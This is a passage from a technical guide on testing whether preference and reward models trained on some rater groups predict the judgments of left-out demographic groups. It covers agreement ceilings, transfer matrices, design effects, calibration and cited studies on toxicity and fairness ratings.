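Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, leaving out a group also removes prompts on its favorite topics from the training data. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

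Holding out American raters removes their judgments from the training data, along with a disproportionate share of the conversations about abortion. If the model then predicts Americans' judgments poorly, the cause could be that their preferences differ from other raters' or that the model trained on too few conversations about abortion. Comparing it with a model trained with a random set of raters held out doesn't fully separate these causes, because that model has trained on other Americans and therefore on more conversations about abortion.

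Participants' identities are associated with the topics they raise, but the effect is probably modest. Kirk and colleagues tested many associations between identity and topic, and 11% were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. People from different backgrounds still often wrote similar prompts. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as random sampling would give. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists. Participants' ratings differed even when the prompts were nearly identical, so topics don't explain all of the disagreement.

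One remedy is to match topics by giving both training sets the same number of conversations about abortion, elections and so on, and discarding the surplus. Another is to measure the group gap only on topics that everyone discusses. If the gap remains, a difference in taste becomes the more likely explanation. Both remedies leave less data to work with, and PRISM doesn't have much.

Shared prompts are better still, because two groups can judge the same responses, but each prompt needs many raters. About 12% of Community Alignment's American raters are 55 or over, so a prompt with ten American raters will have about one older person on average. That is far too few to estimate how older Americans judge its responses, so researchers have to average over many prompts.

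### The risk of choosing only contested comparisons

Comparing similar responses can hide disagreement between people, so one option is to keep only the comparisons that divide them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to build a test for personalized preference models. It kept PRISM participants with at least five pairs, used a language model to select prompts where the best answer depends on the person, and kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. About half of the participants remained. On these pairs, Llama models without special training predicted the participant's choice 52 to 54% of the time, while preference models fine-tuned on the unfiltered data did so 62 to 64% of the time.

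This makes the test hard, but its scores are a poor guide to how a model does on ordinary requests. Some of the difficulty also comes from the selection itself, because when five judges split three to two, at least two must be wrong about any given participant. And AI judges may disagree because two answers are almost equally good, so their disagreement doesn't show that people with different values would choose differently.

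Choosing pairs by human votes can exaggerate the gap between groups. In the example at the start of this section, testing only on pairs with contrasting values would produce a gap of 20 points, although such pairs made up only a tenth of the original test set. Chance can also create a gap. Suppose five people from each of two groups judge each pair, and everyone chooses at random. The groups will differ by at least three votes out of five in about 11 of every 100 pairs. A researcher who keeps only those pairs and tests on the same votes will find a large gap between groups that don't differ.

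An even split between A and B may mean that half of the raters firmly prefer each one, or that everyone is indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous either-or choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from momentary randomness, but that repeated judgments from the same raters can. Raters with firm preferences will give the same answer the second time, while about half of those choosing at random will switch answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters only make up a preference when asked, and that some choices only reflect how the question was presented.

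Contested pairs can be poor training data as well. From a pair that splits the pool evenly, a standard preference model learns only to score both responses the same. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that preference models trained on more ambiguous labels led to worse choices, even when the test data was clean. Training data should contain responses that differ clearly, so that each rater has a reason to choose, along with plenty of comparisons on which most people agree. A split vote is weak evidence that two responses differ clearly, because nearly identical responses will split the vote too.

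Even when responses express different values, raters' choices between them may not reveal much about the raters' own values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined participants' written feedback on PRISM's values and controversy conversations, and only 11.4% of it gave agreement with their values as a reason for their preference. This probably understates the role of values, since PRISM asked for comments on the conversation as a whole. But it fits with the ratings participants gave Kirk and colleagues beforehand, which averaged 86 to 89 out of 100 for the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, and only 54 for the importance of reflecting their values. If the response that expresses traditional values is also the less helpful one, many traditional raters will reject it.

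### A checklist for choosing comparisons

- Before collecting data, write down how the groups might differ, and include prompts where those differences would matter.
- Request contrasting responses together, then read a sample to check that they differ in values and are about equally helpful, accurate and long.
- Put contrasting responses in both the training and the test data.
- Give every group the same prompts where possible. If raters write their own, match the topics.
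- Report the group gap on a random sample of ordinary comparisons, and separately on contested ones.
- Choose contested comparisons using the votes of pilot raters, and keep those votes out of the test.
- Allow ties, and show each rater a few comparisons twice with the order of the responses changed.

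## Measuring the loss of accuracy and its uncertainty

After training the models, researchers can calculate the group gap, which is the accuracy on a group when random raters are left out of training minus the accuracy when the whole group is left out. A gap of 4 points may be noise. If it is real, the groups may disagree a little or a lot, depending on how much the members of each group agree with each other.

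### The agreement ceiling

Let p be the share of a group's raters who prefer the first of two responses. A model that gives each response one fixed score can be right about at most max(p, 1 − p) of them. The agreement ceiling is the average of this over all n comparisons:

ceiling = (1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

A group that splits 90 to 10 on one comparison and 60 to 40 on another has an accuracy ceiling of 75%. For that group, 70% accuracy is close to the best possible, but it would be poor for a group with a ceiling of 95%.

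With only a few raters per comparison, the observed majority share overstates the ceiling. If four raters each toss a coin, the true ceiling is 50%, but the larger side of the vote averages 69%, because four tosses usually split unevenly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports average majority shares for three datasets of human judgments: 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for Reddit TL;DR. MultiPref has four raters per comparison, so its figure is lower than coin-tossing would produce, probably because of how the researchers counted ties. HelpSteer2 has 3.5 on average, and its figure is barely higher than coin-tossing would produce, so neither figure is a safe estimate of the ceiling.

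The rate at which two randomly chosen raters agree, q, doesn't have this bias. It also limits where the ceiling can be:

q ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ + ½√(2q − 1).

This follows from t = |2p − 1|, which measures how lopsided a split is and always lies between 0 and 1. The ceiling is ½ plus half the average of t, while q is ½ plus half the average of t². The ceiling equals q if every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the upper limit if all comparisons are equally lopsided.

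InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting their choices is somewhere between 73% and 84%. The preference models were 72.4% accurate on labelers in their training groups, which is either close to the highest possible accuracy or about 11 points below it. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

### From a loss of accuracy to a share of opposed comparisons

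Suppose that raters side with their own group's majority with probability a on every comparison. Suppose also that the majorities of the training groups and the left-out group oppose each other on a share d of the comparisons. A perfect model of the training majority always gives the higher score to the response that majority prefers. Its accuracy on the left-out group has two parts:

- On the share 1 − d where the majorities agree, it is right with probability a.
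- On the share d where they oppose each other, it is right with probability 1 − a.

Adding these gives

accuracy on the left-out group = (1 − d)a + d(1 − a) = a − d(2a − 1).

In two invented cases, d = 0.10, so the majorities oppose each other equally often. If a = 0.75, accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. If a = 0.60, it falls only from 60% to 58%, because the raters within each group disagree more. A small loss of accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers know how much the raters in each group agree.

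Real models are imperfect, but the formula can be adapted. Suppose a model matches the training majority with probability m, and its mistakes are no more common on opposed comparisons than on others. Its accuracy on the training groups is then A = ma + (1 − m)(1 − a), which can be rearranged as 2A − 1 = (2m − 1)(2a − 1). Its loss of accuracy on the left-out group is d(2m − 1)(2a − 1), so

d = loss of accuracy / (2A − 1).

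This is convenient because A is the measured accuracy on the training groups, and researchers don't need to know a or m. For InstructGPT's 2.8-point drop from 72.4%, d is 0.028 / 0.448, or about 6%. Given the published margins of ±0.9 and ±0.4 points on the two accuracies, d would be roughly between 4% and 8%.

That estimate depends on some doubtful assumptions. One is that raters agree with each other as much on opposed comparisons as on all the others. If the left-out labelers split only 55 to 45 on the comparisons where they opposed the majority, a perfect model would lose 10 points of accuracy on those comparisons instead of about 45, and d would have to be 28% to produce the same drop. Another assumption is that opposed majorities cause the whole drop. Some of it may have another cause, since the 72.4% comes from labelers whose judgments were in the training data.

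The group gap requires even more caution, because the comparison model is trained on a mixed pool. In the earlier example, 160 of the 800 training raters are nurses. If 75% of the nurses prefer response B and 60% of the other raters prefer A, the pool favors A by 424 to 376. A model that perfectly predicts the majority of its training raters then scores A higher whether or not they include nurses. This pair of responses therefore adds nothing to the gap, even though the model is wrong about three quarters of the nurses. The group gap measures how much it helps to include a group in training in its usual proportion. To measure how well the model serves that group, researchers should compare its accuracy with the group's own ceiling or with the accuracy of a model trained only on the group.

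### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix makes the second of these comparisons for every group at once. Each row is a model trained on one group, and each column is a group used for testing. Here is one with invented numbers:

| | Tested on younger raters | Tested on older raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on younger raters** | 70% | 62% |
| **Trained on older raters** | 66% | 64% |

A model trained on younger raters is 8 points less accurate on older raters than on younger ones (top row). Most of this gap arises because the older raters are harder to predict. Even a model trained on other older raters gets only 64% on them (right-hand column). The older raters may be harder to predict because they disagree more with each other.

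Write M(i, j) for the accuracy of a model trained on group i and tested on group j. With k groups, the own-group advantage is

(1/k) Σ M(i, i) − (1/(k(k − 1))) Σ M(i, j), where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j.

In the example, the own-group advantage is 67% − 64%, or 3 points. It doesn't change if a whole column is lower by the same amount because that group is harder to predict, or if a whole row is lower by the same amount because that group supplied poor training data. It is therefore a better summary than a comparison within a row.

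An average over groups can hide a large own-group advantage in one of them. If the advantage is zero in ten countries and 11 points in an eleventh, the average is 1 point. Researchers should therefore also report the advantage for each group j, which is M(j, j) minus the average of the rest of column j.

### Counting raters instead of judgments

Suppose a test set contains 60 raters who each judged 50 comparisons, and the model is right about 70% of the 3,000 judgments. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a margin of ±1.6 points. This margin is too small because the formula treats the 3,000 judgments as independent, whereas a model that misjudges a rater's taste for short answers will be wrong about that rater repeatedly.

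Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies to texts written by the same person. With B judgments per rater, it is

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1).

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the model's correctness that comes from differences between raters. It is 0 if the model predicts all raters equally well and 1 if it is always right about some raters and always wrong about the rest. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

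If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 49 = 3.45. The 3,000 judgments then carry as much information as about 870 independent ones, so even this small correlation nearly doubles the margin of error, to ±3 points.

The same formula shows how best to spend money on raters. These examples all assume an accuracy of 70% and a ρ of 0.05:

| Raters | Judgments each | Total judgments | Design effect | 95% margin |
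|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 3.45 | ±3.0 points |
| 60 | 200 | 12,000 | 10.95 | ±2.7 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1.45 | ±2.0 points |
| 560 | 50 | 28,000 | 3.45 | ±1.0 point |

Collecting four times as many judgments from the same 60 people hardly narrows the margin of error, and no number of extra judgments from them would bring it below ±2.6 points. Spreading the original 3,000 judgments over 300 people narrows it more. Measuring accuracy on a group to within a point takes hundreds of raters from that group, and few datasets have that many except from the largest groups.

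Because both models are tested on the same comparisons, researchers can estimate the group gap by subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's for each test rater. The gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. This method accounts for the correlation within each rater's judgments without estimating ρ. It also removes a lot of noise, because comparisons on which the models agree contribute zero to the difference.

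Suppose the 40 test nurses from the earlier example each judge 20 comparisons, and the gap is 4 points. If the two models disagree on 20% of the comparisons and ρ is again 0.05, the margin is about ±4.3 points, so the true gap could be zero. Rotating the folds until all 200 nurses have been tested reduces the margin to about ±1.9 points, which would make the same gap fairly convincing.

Simple formulas for confidence intervals are less reliable with few people. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.1 and around 30 texts per person, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. With 20 people, intervals corrected only for the effective sample size contained it 93.0% of the time. Also using the wider t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one, raised this to 94.7%.

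Anglin also tested bootstraps, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random. Redrawing people and keeping all of their texts achieved 91.7%. Redrawing people and then texts within each person achieved 94.7%, but made intervals too wide when each person had only a few texts.

Errors on the same prompt can also be correlated. If 50 raters judge the same pair of responses, one bad prediction can produce 50 mistakes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for related questions. A test across groups must also account for repeated raters, for example by resampling both raters and prompts in the bootstrap.

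*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether an analysis tracks who gave each rating. The study simulated two models, one that matched human raters and one with 30% of its answers scrambled, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 for accuracy when the analysis ignored who had rated what. Tracking raters across conversations raised it to 0.045. On a set of toxicity ratings, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500.

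If researchers want to generalize beyond the groups they studied, those groups are also a sample. An average gap over five countries is weak evidence about a sixth, even with thousands of raters in each. *GYROval* (2026), which concerns measuring cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that standard errors adjusted for clusters need about 50 clusters to be reliable. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time. With only five countries, reporting each country's result is safer than attaching a margin of error to their average.

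A model's accuracy depends partly on the random seed that sets its starting parameters and the order of its training data. Suppose seeds shift a measured gap by about 1 point and the sampling of raters shifts it by 1.5. The combined standard error is then 1.8 points with one seed and 1.6 with three, and more seeds cannot bring it below 1.5. Repeating the training a few times is worthwhile, but after that the money is better spent on more raters. Testing three seeds on the same 3,000 judgments by 60 people does not add any judgments, and counting them as 9,000 would understate the uncertainty.

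### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the standard measure, but it can hide low accuracy for a small group, as in the earlier 80-20 pool. Public benchmarks of preference models are even less informative about groups. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, note that disagreement between raters limited accuracy on older test sets to between 60 and 70%. Their benchmark, RewardBench, therefore consists mostly of comparisons where one response is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug in the other response's code. This makes sense for testing competence, but a preference model could get every such comparison right whoever its raters were, so a high score is no evidence that it suits a particular group.

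Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, reveals a failure that the average hides. But the worst-scoring group may simply be the one whose members disagree most. Suppose a model gets 62% on a group with a ceiling of 65%, and 71% on a group with a ceiling of 85%. If all comparisons within a group are equally lopsided, then by the earlier formula for A, the model matches the first group's majority on 90% of comparisons and the second group's on only 80%, so it serves the first group better despite its lower accuracy there.

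Noise also makes the worst group look worse than it is. If a model is equally accurate on ten groups and each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points, the lowest of the ten measurements will be about 2.3 points too low on average. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the raters to identify the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy.

### Predicting how people split

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. If 70% of people prefer a response, a model that predicts 51% support and one that predicts 99% are counted as equally accurate. Calibration compares the predicted share with the real one. Halpern and colleagues measure it as the average of (p̂ − p)², where p̂ is the predicted share of people who prefer the first response and p is the real share. On a comparison that splits 70 to 30, a prediction of 70% has an error of zero and a prediction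 of 99% has an error of 0.084.

This measure also needs many raters. Halpern and colleagues prove that even a perfect model will appear to have some error, because a handful of votes gives only an imprecise estimate of p. With four raters and a true split of 70 to 30, that error averages 0.0525, more than half the error of the overconfident prediction. Researchers should also calculate calibration separately for each group, since opposite errors can cancel when groups are pooled, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

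A model's calibration can get much worse while its accuracy stays the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated preferences, once with the share of votes for each response and once with only the majority's choice. On a separate preference benchmark, their accuracies were nearly identical, at 59.2% and 59.5%, but their average losses were 0.73 and 1.25. The second model was so overconfident that its loss was much higher than the 0.69 it would have got by always predicting an even split.

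The share of people who prefer a response matters most where tastes differ. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three people to estimate how many out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A small preference model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer and at 0.57 on prompts with several. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimates are guesses about other people, not votes, but one would expect a model trained on single choices to have a lower correlation on prompts with several correct answers.

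Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for *Diverging Preferences*, the best-known study of how preference models handle split votes. Both datasets had previously come only with combined labels. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. They read a sample of the disagreements to find the causes. Differing tastes for long or short answers played a part in about 40% of the sample, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement therefore looked like a real difference in what people wanted.

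They then trained 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models and compared how strongly the models favored one response. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority votes gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% when raters agreed and 80% when they were divided. Training on every individual vote lowered these to 67% and 66%, so the model was less confident overall but still about equally confident in both cases.

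Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference between scores could identify the pairs that divided raters. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree, where 0.5 is chance. The standard models trained on these two datasets scored between 0.44 and 0.49. An alternative that predicts a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref. Its accuracy was 66.4%, against 66.3% for the standard model trained on majority votes, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

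These are 2024 results from fairly small models, and the test set had only 178 divisive pairs for MultiPref and 147 for HelpSteer2. Later work by Fang and colleagues addresses a weakness in predicting a mean and a variance. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the variance. They fix the scale by adding rough labels of whether each response is good, normal or bad, which they get from AI judges or other preference models.

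*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) trains a model that turns random noise into a possible score for a response, so repeated draws can form several clusters. On HelpSteer2, the draws formed separate clusters for 38% of responses whose human helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63% of those with both high and low ratings. The predictions follow human disagreement, but the method still finds separate clusters for many responses that raters agreed on and misses more than a third of the polarized ones.

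None of these experiments left out a group of raters. A model that learns how opinions vary within its rater pool may get better at recognizing divisive comparisons in general, and some of those will also divide people outside the pool. But its training data contain no direct evidence of disagreements that appear only when an absent group is included. Researchers could leave out a group and check whether predicted variance is higher on the comparisons where that group disagrees with the training majority.

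### Ranking whole systems

Developers often care more about which of two systems people prefer than about individual comparisons. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a direct test of preference models on this question. Nine preference models each chose the best responses to 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a chatbot on each model's choices and ranked the chatbots using 12,190 votes from visitors to the Arena site.

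A model can rank chatbots correctly even when it is often wrong about individuals, because errors in both directions cancel out. A difference between groups can also reverse the ranking while hardly affecting accuracy. Suppose the majority of raters in the training groups prefers chatbot X's response to chatbot Y's on 54% of prompts, while the majority of nurses prefers it on 46%. The two majorities may disagree on as few as 8% of prompts. If raters side with their group's majority 75% of the time, a model that always predicts the training majority's preference is only 4 points less accurate on nurses, but it picks the wrong chatbot for them. If the majorities instead disagree on 20% of prompts, and nurses favor X on half of those, accuracy falls by 10 points but the ranking stays the same.

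A test across groups should therefore include a separate ranking for each group, but this takes many votes. LMArena collected about 190 votes for each pair of chatbots, which gives a margin of roughly ±7 points on a single win rate. A group that cast a tenth of those votes would have 19 per pair, far too few to tell 54% from 46%.

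## Leaving out demographic groups

Suppose a researcher has data from young, middle-aged and older raters. In a leave-one-group-out test for the older raters, the researcher trains a model on the other two groups and tests it on the older one. Researchers more often train a model on one group, such as the young, and test it on each of the others. Training on one group can exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because a developer who fails to recruit older people will usually still have middle-aged ones. It also leaves the model less data to learn from.

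When an attribute has only two groups, both designs train the same model, because leaving out women means training on men. The designs then differ in what researchers compare that model with. To measure a group gap, they also need a model trained on an equally large mixture of men and women. The closest studies to this are about moderating online comments rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers.

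### Men's and women's ratings of toxic comments

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. For every comment with both male and female raters, they drew ten of the men's ratings at random, allowing repeats, and averaged them to get a men's label. They made women's labels and mixed labels in the same way. They trained ten simple classifiers on each kind of label, using only the words and two-word phrases in the comments, and tested them on new comments.

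These are the true positive rates, the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught:

| | By women's labels | By men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on men's labels** | 42% | 46% |
| **Trained on women's labels** | 43% | 47% |

Classifiers trained on men's labels and those trained on women's labels both missed more of the comments that women considered toxic than of those men did, and training on women's labels hardly helped. The average was 44.5% whether classifiers were tested on labels from the group they were trained on or from the other group, so there was no own-group advantage. Binns and colleagues describe the misses as more false positives by women's standards, but missed toxic comments are false negatives, and false positive rates were similar for men's and women's labels.

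Women's labels were probably just harder to predict. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 compared with 0.494 for men (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Women also made up only 29% of the workers, so a typical comment had about three female raters. Ten random draws from three people mostly repeat the same three opinions, so their average is noisier than one from five or six men.

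The classifiers trained on mixed labels had the highest true positive rates on all three kinds of test label, so a classifier trained only on men's labels did worse on women's labels than one trained on both. This could reflect a small gap between the groups, but mixed labels also draw on more people per comment, which makes them less noisy, and that alone could explain the improvement. The test also held out comments and not raters, so many of the women who provided the test labels had probably helped to label the training comments too. Binns and colleagues chose gender because it gave them large, balanced samples, and they don't claim to have established anything general about gender and offense.

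### A transfer matrix for judgments of fairness

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied a task a little closer to preference modeling, because raters compared two online comments. The comments in each pair mentioned different groups of people. For example, one comment asked how many Muslims lived in a town and the other asked how many Lutherans did. Raters decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other.

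Lerner and colleagues recruited 1,000 American crowdworkers, who each judged 20 pairs from a set of 1,500 on which earlier raters had disagreed. Classifiers trained on these pairs alone did little better than chance, so the researchers added several thousand less divisive pairs from an older dataset. This made training possible but reduced the share of pairs on which groups were most likely to differ.

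They trained BERT classifiers on each group's labels separately and tested them on every group defined by the same attribute, using 20 random splits of the data. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on pairs labeled "unfair" and the accuracy on the rest, so guessing gets 50%. These are the results for race:

| | Tested on non-white raters | Tested on white raters |
|---|---|---|
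| **Trained on non-white raters** | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| **Trained on white raters** | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| **Trained on everyone** | 57.4% | 64.5% |

White raters were easier to predict than non-white raters, whichever group supplied the training data. The classifier trained on white raters was 8.1 points more accurate on white raters than on non-white ones, and the classifier trained on non-white raters was also more accurate on white raters, by 2.5 points. So the 8.1-point gap alone doesn't show that the first classifier learned a distinctly white point of view.

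Training on white raters also gave a higher average over the two test groups (62.5%) than training on non-white raters (56.9%). About two thirds of the raters were white, so the classifier trained on them probably had around twice as much data.

The own-group advantage removes both of these effects. Accuracy averages 61.05% when the training and test groups match and 58.25% when they differ, an advantage of 2.8 points. This calculation assumes that the effects of the training data and the test group add up. If they multiply instead, as in the earlier formula for accuracy, better training data helps more on raters who are easier to predict. Based on the other three cells, a model trained and tested on white raters would then reach about 62% without any own-group effect. It actually reached 66.5%, so a larger dataset is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

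The average of 2.8 points combines opposite results for the two groups. Compared with training on the other group, training on a group's own raters improved predictions by 8.4 points for white raters but worsened them by 2.8 points for non-white raters. Because the two training sets differed in size, these results don't show that white people are a better guide to non-white people's judgments than other non-white people are. Retraining both classifiers on equal amounts of data would help to settle whether they are.

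Since there are only two racial groups here, the table also contains leave-one-group-out results. Leaving non-white raters out of training slightly raised accuracy on them, from 57.4% to 58.4%. Leaving out white raters lowered accuracy on them from 64.5% to 58.1%. However, the classifier trained on everyone had about three times as much data as the one trained on non-white raters, so the 6.4-point loss can't be attributed to group differences alone.

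### Age, gender and politics

The same calculation for the other attributes gives smaller own-group advantages:

| Attribute | Average own-group advantage | Advantage for each test group |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +2.8 (±1.3) | White +8.4, non-white −2.8 |
| Age | +0.9 (±1.8) | Under 38 +5.5, 38 and over −3.8 |
| Gender | −0.8 (±1.5) | Women −0.7, men −0.9 |
| Politics | −0.4 (±0.9) | Republicans +0.5, Democrats about 0, independents −1.7 |

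The margins combine the published 95% confidence intervals as if the cells were independent. They cover only the variation between random splits, and would be wider if they also accounted for the choice of raters. Even without that widening, only the advantage for race is clearly above zero. Lerner and colleagues never trained a classifier on two of the three political groups together, so the design for politics was not leave-one-group-out.

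Disagreement within groups accounts for some of the pattern. On an index that is 0 when everyone in a group agrees and 0.5 when the group splits evenly, raters under 38 scored 0.36 and older raters scored 0.12. The classifiers predicted the younger raters less well, with an average of 57.8% compared with 61.0% for the older raters.

The index doesn't explain the results for race, though. Non-white raters had the lowest score of any group, 0.11, and were still the hardest to predict. The index is also biased towards low scores in small groups, because when only one member of a group judged a pair, it counts that pair as perfect agreement.

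The amount of training data probably also matters, but this is hard to check for age because the published counts conflict. One table lists 54% of raters as under 38, while the counts in another work out to 17%.

### Guessing what the average American thinks

Lerner and colleagues trained the classifiers on raters' guesses about how "the average American" would answer, because for most pairs in the older dataset, the raters had not said what they themselves considered fair. People from different groups can make similar guesses about the public even when their own views differ, so these classifiers could transfer between groups better than classifiers trained on the raters' own views would.

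The new survey asked raters for their own opinions and for their guesses about the average American's. The two matched 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ people and 90% of the time among people over 67. Compared with younger raters, those aged 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of finding unequal treatment acceptable themselves, but 1.27 times the odds of expecting the average American to find it acceptable. (The paper's text reverses both comparisons.) A transfer matrix for people's own opinions could therefore look quite different from one for their guesses, at least for age.

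Before each test, the researchers used some of the test group's labels to choose the classifier's cutoff between "unfair" and "not unfair". If one group is simply more willing than another to call something unfair, this removes much of the difference. A developer with no data from a group could not make this adjustment.

A random split would have the opposite effect if it could put the same rater's labels in both the training and test sets. A classifier tested on its own group would then be tested on some raters it was trained on, while one tested on another group would not. This would inflate the own-group advantage, as happened with familiar raters in *Beyond Demographics*.

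### Giving each group an equal vote

Lerner and colleagues also combined their nine single-group classifiers into an ensemble that decides by majority vote. For eight of the nine groups, the ensemble was more accurate than the classifier trained on everyone. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% on non-white raters and from 63.0% to 68.4% on white raters. It was almost unchanged on the ninth group, raters under 38.

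They then divided the raters into 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The ensemble was significantly better for nine of these and not significantly worse for any. The largest gain, about 10 points, was for non-white Republican women aged 38 and over, but that group had only five raters.

Lerner and colleagues compared their ensemble only with a single classifier, so it isn't clear that the demographic groups mattered. They suggest that the ensemble works by giving every group the same weight, however many labels it supplied. But voting among nine classifiers tends to cancel out some of their errors no matter how the data are divided. White raters, who already dominated the data, gained at least as much as non-white raters, which is hard to explain by better representation alone. A good control would be an ensemble of nine classifiers trained on random groups of raters, like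 the shuffled groups in the toxicity study by Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues.

### When the comments are about the raters

Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographics to matter more when raters judge comments about their own group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) provides suitable data for testing this. The researchers recruited separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people in neither group, all in the United States. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments. The researchers had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

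On a four-point toxicity scale, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on 12.5%. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. With only five raters per pool, some of these differences must be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain why they were more common when a comment mentioned an identity group.

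The differences between the rater pools went in both directions and mostly canceled out. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and not significantly different from those of the African American pool. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the groups had nearly the same standards and miss the comments on which they disagreed.

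The recruitment process may have hidden further disagreement. All the raters were between 18 and 35 and had to answer at least 75% of the questions in a screening test correctly. However, Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous questions about the two identity groups out of that test.

They trained a BERT classifier on each pool's ratings and tested the three classifiers on public datasets. On HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's classifier did best, with an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool's and 0.709 for the African American pool's. On ordinary news comments, the African American pool's classifier did best (0.914) and the LGBTQ pool's did worst (0.869).

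People outside the three pools labeled these test sets, so the results don't show how well a classifier predicts the ratings of the pool it was trained on or of the other two. But Goyal and colleagues have published all 382,500 annotations, which anyone could use to calculate a full transfer matrix, or to train on each pair of pools and test on the third. Since every pool judged the same comments, differences in topic couldn't distort the comparison.

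More recently, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built a toxicity classifier with separate components for the race of the rater and the race of the people a post is about. They used its predictions of how the targeted group would rate each post. On a hate speech dataset, its average F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for a model that accounted only for who the post was about.

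This is some of the better evidence that a rater's group can help predict judgments about that group. But the two models also differ in design, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement. The new model still performed unevenly, catching 70% of toxic posts for Black people and 53% for Asian people. In the main experiments, Gupta and colleagues included every rater group in training, so those experiments didn't test how the model would do on a group left out of training.

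### Whose opinions existing preference models favor

A different approach is to examine finished preference models and see whose views their scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open models, using 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion surveys:

1. The preference model scores each possible answer as if it were a chatbot's response to the question.
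2. A softmax formula turns the scores into percentages. It divides e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all the answers.
3. Elle compares these percentages with the answers given by each of 60 demographic groups. A perfect match scores 1 and the greatest possible mismatch scores 0.

Elle also applied this method to PRISM, where the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 for one preference model to 0.93 for another. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of demographic group.

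However, the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 better than they matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

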